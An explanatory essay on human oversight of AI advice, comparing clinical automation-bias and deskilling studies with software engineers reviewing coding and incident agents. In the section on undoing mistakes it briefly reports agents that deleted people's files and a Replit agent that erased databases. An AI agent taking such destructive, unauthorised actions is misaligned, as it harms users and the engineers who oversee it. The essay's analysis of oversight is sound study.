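Deciding before seeing the advice, like checking it, works only if the person can do the task without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether regular use of AI weakens that ability. In a colonoscopy, a physician uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live picture.

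The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared examinations they did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

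The drop may have causes other than lost skill. Sánchez lists trends over time, changes in patient mix and seasonal variation, none of which a before-and-after comparison can rule out. Even if the software did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but become less vigilant because they had grown used to a prompt. Reduced vigilance would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but the study does not distinguish between them.

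Later research has not settled the matter. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which endoscopists' unaided performance did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as reassuring.

Even if the decline is real, it should be weighed against the software's benefits. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 points. If detection rises by that much with the AI on and falls by 6 points with it off, patients as a whole are worse off only if the AI is off in more than about 60% to 70% of examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so the result is approximate. An on-call engineer may care less about the average, because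 the network failure they have to repair can also make the agent unavailable.

Novices have no established skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire one. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, however, novices who had AI help on the first 15 scans were about 10 points more accurate on the next 15 without it than novices who had worked alone throughout. The AI gave probabilities and features to compare with each scan, so the novices still had to reach the diagnosis themselves.

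### Developers learning a new library

A coding assistant can give users a finished answer, which leaves them much less to work out. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured the effect on 52 developers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

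Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was largest on debugging, probably because developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also one of the skills engineers most need to check an agent's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with the assistant by how they had used it.

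| How developers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
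| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and developers chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect curiosity or ability. Still, the table is some evidence that the assistant itself does not prevent learning. Asking for explanations after receiving the code took less than five minutes longer than pure delegation, and a manager could reasonably encourage it until there is better evidence.

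The experiment measured learning over about an hour, whereas the colonoscopy study concerned skills that people already had. The experiment cannot show whether a senior engineer who delegates for a year gets worse at debugging. It also tested a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more because using an agent takes even less thought.

Two other studies suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. People who requested help did worse once it was gone, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A practice style typical of the AI era was associated with slower improvement among most users,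 but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. In both studies people chose how to work, so weaker or less motivated participants may have relied more on AI.

To stay able to work without the agent, an engineer could investigate some minor incidents alone and read the agent's diagnosis afterwards. This provides practice and lets the engineer form a judgment before seeing the advice. Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate tests of clinicians' unaided performance as a safety measure. A software team could similarly replay old outages with the agent switched off and record how long each engineer takes to find the cause. Everyday output with the agent is a poor substitute for such a test, because Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with AI help overestimated their performance without it.

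## How an engineer's situation differs from a clinician's

Engineers can usually find out what caused an old outage by replaying it, while clinicians often have a harder time learning whether advice was right. This is one of several differences that affect how far the clinical findings apply to software.

### What it costs to check

Finding out whether a piece of advice is right takes time and effort. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments in which people could check a system's output and also do the task by hand. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks, typically where people had to diagnose a problem and the advice was complicated to verify, although most researchers in aviation and process control believed it arises only when people do several tasks at once.

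An engineer reading an agent's account of an outage is in that position. But the evidence that complexity itself causes the bias is weak, because the review compared different experiments, and few of them reported a significance test against a control group. Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the cases in their own prescribing experiment, and it made no difference. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who find a task hard may keep relying on automated advice even when they would do better alone, but they may trust the automation less if it makes more obvious errors on hard tasks.

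*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examines which handbook entries the same 120 students opened and for how long. Students who used the handbook spent only about a minute reading it per case, whether the case had three drugs or eight. That was about a third of the median 2 minutes 45 seconds they took on a three-drug case, and about a fifth of the 5 minutes 25 seconds they took on an eight-drug case. Each drug therefore got less than half as much reading time in the eight-drug cases.

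Students also spent a smaller share of their time reading the handbook when the software gave alerts. The share was 34% without alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were right. Of the students who read the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe drug. In the rule for when to check, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, and here it was only about 54%. Overload is unlikely to explain this, since an earlier analysis of the experiment found that students who missed unsafe drugs had experienced less mental load than those who caught them.

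The table sets this check beside three that engineers make. The engineering times are rough estimates.

| What the person checks | Time | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| A drug alert | About a minute | A handbook entry written independently of the alert |
| A small code change with existing unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Whether the code gives the expected results |
| A large code change | An hour or more | The reviewer's own understanding of the code |
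| An outage diagnosis | Minutes to days | Whether the fault stops after the repair and stays away |

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. It is quicker to use than the handbook and much harder to misread, so an engineer with good tests is better placed than the students were. But an engineer reviewing a large change is worse placed than the students. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment needed 42 minutes to review even a small program unaided, and they could not check in a handbook whether they had understood it.

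Tests protect the engineer less when the agent wrote them. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over £100, not counting delivery. An agent that wrongly includes delivery in the total may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, and every test will pass. The drug handbook did not have this weakness, because its editors played no part in producing the false alerts.

When an agent tests its own changes, the tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the request, and the effect can be large. Suppose 15 of 100 changes are wrong, correct changes always pass, and independent tests catch 80% of the errors. Three wrong changes then remain among the 88 that pass, or 3.4%. If 5 of the 15 errors come from a misunderstanding that the agent's tests repeat, the tests miss those 5 and catch 80% of the other 10. Seven wrong changes then remain among the 92 that pass, or 7.6%. An engineer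 can make the checks more independent by writing down the expected results for a few cases before the agent starts.

Even independent tests cover only part of what a team wants from its code. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a brief summary of research on coding agents, reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed a benchmark's tests for poor code quality or broken conventions.

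Outage diagnoses are the hardest of the three to check. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that helped eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services with 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. The agent consulted the team's runbook, a set of instructions for handling known faults, and posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. Based on the weekly figures, the average ticket stayed open for about five days. Much of that time may have been spent waiting, but the engineers received an explanation long before they could know whether it was right.

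The study measured how quickly engineers closed tickets and how the runbook changed, but not how accurate the diagnoses were. It had no comparison team. Alarm tickets took slightly longer to close in the second phase (4.7 days on average) than in the first (4.2). The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model. A newer one would probably give better diagnoses, but slow, intermittent faults would still take just as long to appear.

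### Undoing a mistake

Version control stores earlier states of the code, so an engineer can usually reverse a bad commit (a saved set of changes) within minutes. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of their actions that involved a language model. But a team can restore a deleted production table only if it has a working backup, and even then customers may lose whatever they entered since the last backup. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, mention agents that deleted people's files and an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

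Some clinical decisions are reversible too. A pharmacist can cancel an order before a nurse gives the drug, and a physician can restart a drug that a colleague needlessly withheld. But nobody can take back a dose after the patient has swallowed it. Engineers can revert ordinary code changes, so they may follow wrong advice about them as often as clinicians do but with much less harm. A command that deletes data is closer to the clinical case because it may be impossible to undo.

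Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it. Suppose a wrong change costs half an hour if the team spots it within a day and 40 hours if it doesn't, because by then the code has corrupted customer records. If the team spots 95% of wrong changes in time, the average cost is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.5 hours

Two of those 2.5 hours come from the 5% that nobody noticed. Noticing 99% instead of 95% would cut the average to 0.9 hours, whereas making every revert instantaneous would only cut it to 2.0.

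Engineers can also make an irreversible action reversible. An agent asked to remove a table could rename it first, wait a week, and delete it only if nothing has broken. Physicians sometimes start with a low dose for a similar reason, but they can rarely postpone all of the risk.

### Finding out that the advice was wrong

A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out until the patient's next screening, years later, or may never find out. A physician who withholds a good drug because of a false alert may see the patient recover slowly and have no reason to connect this to the withheld drug. With such poor feedback, people learn little about when to trust the software. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment failed to notice that the software was missing twice as many cancers as before.

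Engineers often find out within seconds that a suggestion was wrong, because the code fails to compile or a test fails. This feedback should help them learn faster than clinicians which suggestions to doubt, though none of the clinical experiments tested the idea directly. The feedback should help most with small, frequent tasks that have a definite result.

Outages give much less clear feedback. If an agent wrongly blames a memory leak and the engineer restarts the service, the service can still recover, because a restart clears many other faults too. The team then records a memory leak, and the real fault returns a month later. Someone who judges the agent by how often its advice ended the outage will overrate its diagnoses.

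Security flaws give even less warning, because a flawed program works normally until an attacker finds the flaw. With these flaws, an engineer's position is close to the radiologist's.

D'Antonio and Xie's system could collect better feedback. When an engineer closed a ticket, an agent compared its first assessment with what had resolved the problem and suggested additions to the runbook. A team could use the same comparison to count how often the first assessment was right for each kind of fault. A person should do the counting, or at least check a sample, because an agent that misread the incident may also misread its resolution.

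### Longer jobs, and more of them

A drug alert concerns one order, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment judged one image at a time. Agents now take on much longer work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

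The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, and every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

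Agents do worse on the tasks people give them at work than on benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with OpenAI's internal data. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time was 33 times as long in the benchmark-based estimate as in OpenAI's data. Real requests are often vague and depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Engineers who delegate such tasks must judge hours' worth of work, much of which will be wrong or unfinished.

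The length of a job matters because one wrong decision early on can spoil the rest. An agent that makes 40 independent decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets all 40 right only 67% of the time. The real figure may be higher, since agents find and correct some of their own mistakes. But the person who receives the finished work doesn't see the individual decisions without looking for them. We can learn little about this problem from the clinical experiments, since almost all of them presented advice that a person could take in at a glance.

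The amount of work has grown as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this ratio measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve, but it still gives an idea of how much checking is needed. If checking took a tenth of the agents' running time, each researcher would spend about two and a half hours a day on it (3.1 × 8 × 0.1). Researchers who don't have that time may read less about each result, like the students who spent the same minute reading whether there were eight drugs or three.

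### Who answers for the result

Clinicians who prescribe with decision support must still make sure their prescriptions are safe. D'Antonio and Xie likewise told their engineers that the agent was an assistant and that the engineers still made the decisions. All eight engineers came from the team that had built the service, so any who accepted a poor diagnosis could expect to deal with the consequences. A hospital doctor, by contrast, may never see a patient again after going off shift.

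In other ways responsibility for an agent's work is less clear. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is partly the author and partly the reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. It helps that this developer knows best what the change should do, but he or she also wants the task finished and may review the change with the same misunderstanding that went into the request. A hospital pharmacist who checks a physician's prescription lacks that knowledge of what was intended, but has no such conflict of interest.

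### When the adviser is usually right

Most clinical research on automation bias is about how to stop people from following bad advice. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues drew attention to the opposite problem, that people can gain almost nothing from good advice. Physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected its answers, but others may have asked it narrow questions and never seen the diagnosis it would have given on its own. These tools were still new then, and in a later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians using a tool designed for collaboration scored within five points of the model.

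Kinniment and colleagues found that, on coding and optimisation tasks, current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so an engineer who overrules such a model will often replace a good answer with a worse one.

Suppose an engineer rejects 10% of right advice and follows 60% of wrong advice. The table shows how the errors change as the adviser improves.

| Share of advice that is right | Right advice rejected, per 100 recommendations | Wrong advice followed, per 100 recommendations |
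|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| 86% | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.6 |

When more than about 86% of the agent's advice is correct, an engineer with the same habits will reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. If the two errors are equally harmful, training people to be more suspicious would then increase the overall harm.

Rejecting right advice and following wrong advice often do different amounts of harm. If rejecting right advice wastes an hour and following wrong advice wastes 100, the last row means 9.9 hours lost to rejection and 60 lost to acceptance. Rejection can also do more harm than acceptance. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

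Average accuracy can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of which touch live customer data, and is right 98% of the time. If its accuracy on those five dropped to 80%, it would make about one dangerous mistake instead of almost none, but its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Real agents' success rates vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of their checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. If nine in ten of a team's requests were training-run checks and the rest were these coding tasks, the agents would succeed about 74% of the time overall. An engineer who relied on that average would greatly overestimate the agents' 25% chance of success on the coding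 tasks.

AI agents tend to be weakest where their work is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of judgement in which models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. An engineer can therefore rely on an agent most safely where a test would expose its mistakes. The engineer still needs to use their own judgement to choose between two designs or decide whether a risky release can wait until Monday.

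Evidence from outside both fields suggests that people reject a lot of good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received a recommendation that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time.

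The gap is probably much smaller than it appears from these figures. The 516 trials in the analysis are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so "rejected" seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. If the advice was correct in half of the trials, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. They were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, and at that rate about 59 of the 258 first answers were wrong. Cadets corrected 29 of these and kept 30. In the trials with incorrect advice, they gave up 20 right answers. Rejecting correct advice would then still be the more common error, but by about three to two rather than eleven to one.

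Counting only the cases where the advice contradicted the cadet changes the comparison. On the same assumptions, cadets in these cases rejected about half of the correct advice and followed about a tenth of the wrong advice. They could therefore tell the two apart, unlike Goddard's general practitioners, probably because they could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The time limit and partly hidden aircraft may have made their first answers less accurate than in practice. If so, they rejected more correct advice than this estimate implies. Having to answer first may also have made them reluctant to change their minds.

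The cadets were also less likely to be misled than young, university-educated members of the public. When the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public group, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but it could also have other causes, since the public group took the test three years earlier and the cadets chose to take part.

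### How developers oversee agents at work

Experiments present people with advice and record whether they accept it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found that their oversight involved much more than accepting or rejecting advice. Before the agent started, the developers configured what it could do and worked out a plan with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards.

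An engineer can take precautions before an agent starts work, such as denying it access to the live database. A physician has no close equivalent and usually responds to alerts that somebody else designed. This difference affects how to interpret the figures on permission prompts, because an engineer loses little by approving commands carelessly if the agent already has no access to the live database. The clinical findings about last-minute decisions apply most strongly to engineers who have skipped these precautions.

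The same developers found agent-written code difficult to review and took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". That aim is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but relying on passing tests is least reliable when the agent also wrote the tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the evidence comes from interviews about what they remembered doing, not from a count of the errors they caught.

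Dhanorkar and colleagues also summarise a December 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who observed and surveyed experienced developers. These developers rarely accepted an agent's code unchanged. They considered code produced in one attempt unreliable, so they repeatedly steered the agent and edited its work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so developers may now have good reason to intervene less, or may have got out of the habit.

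Zhou and colleagues watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud, and labelled 2,013 separate actions. They judged that 48.8% of all actions were biased, as were 56.4% of actions involving a language model. These figures imply a share of about 44% for the remaining actions. The paper's abstract instead describes the 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but the counts cannot support both readings. The most common bias in actions with a model was favouring a quick result, at 19.3%. In another 12.6%, the source of a suggestion swayed the developer.

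These numbers are weak evidence of how often the developers made mistakes, because the researchers inferred bias from what people did and said, and a biased choice can still turn out well. Most participants also used chat assistants or code completion, not agents that work alone for hours. Developers were biased in over 40% of the actions that had nothing to do with AI, so some of what looks like overreliance on an agent is ordinary haste.

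Records of public projects seem more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or an author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More of the agents' changes may now get a human review while each reviewer looks less carefully.
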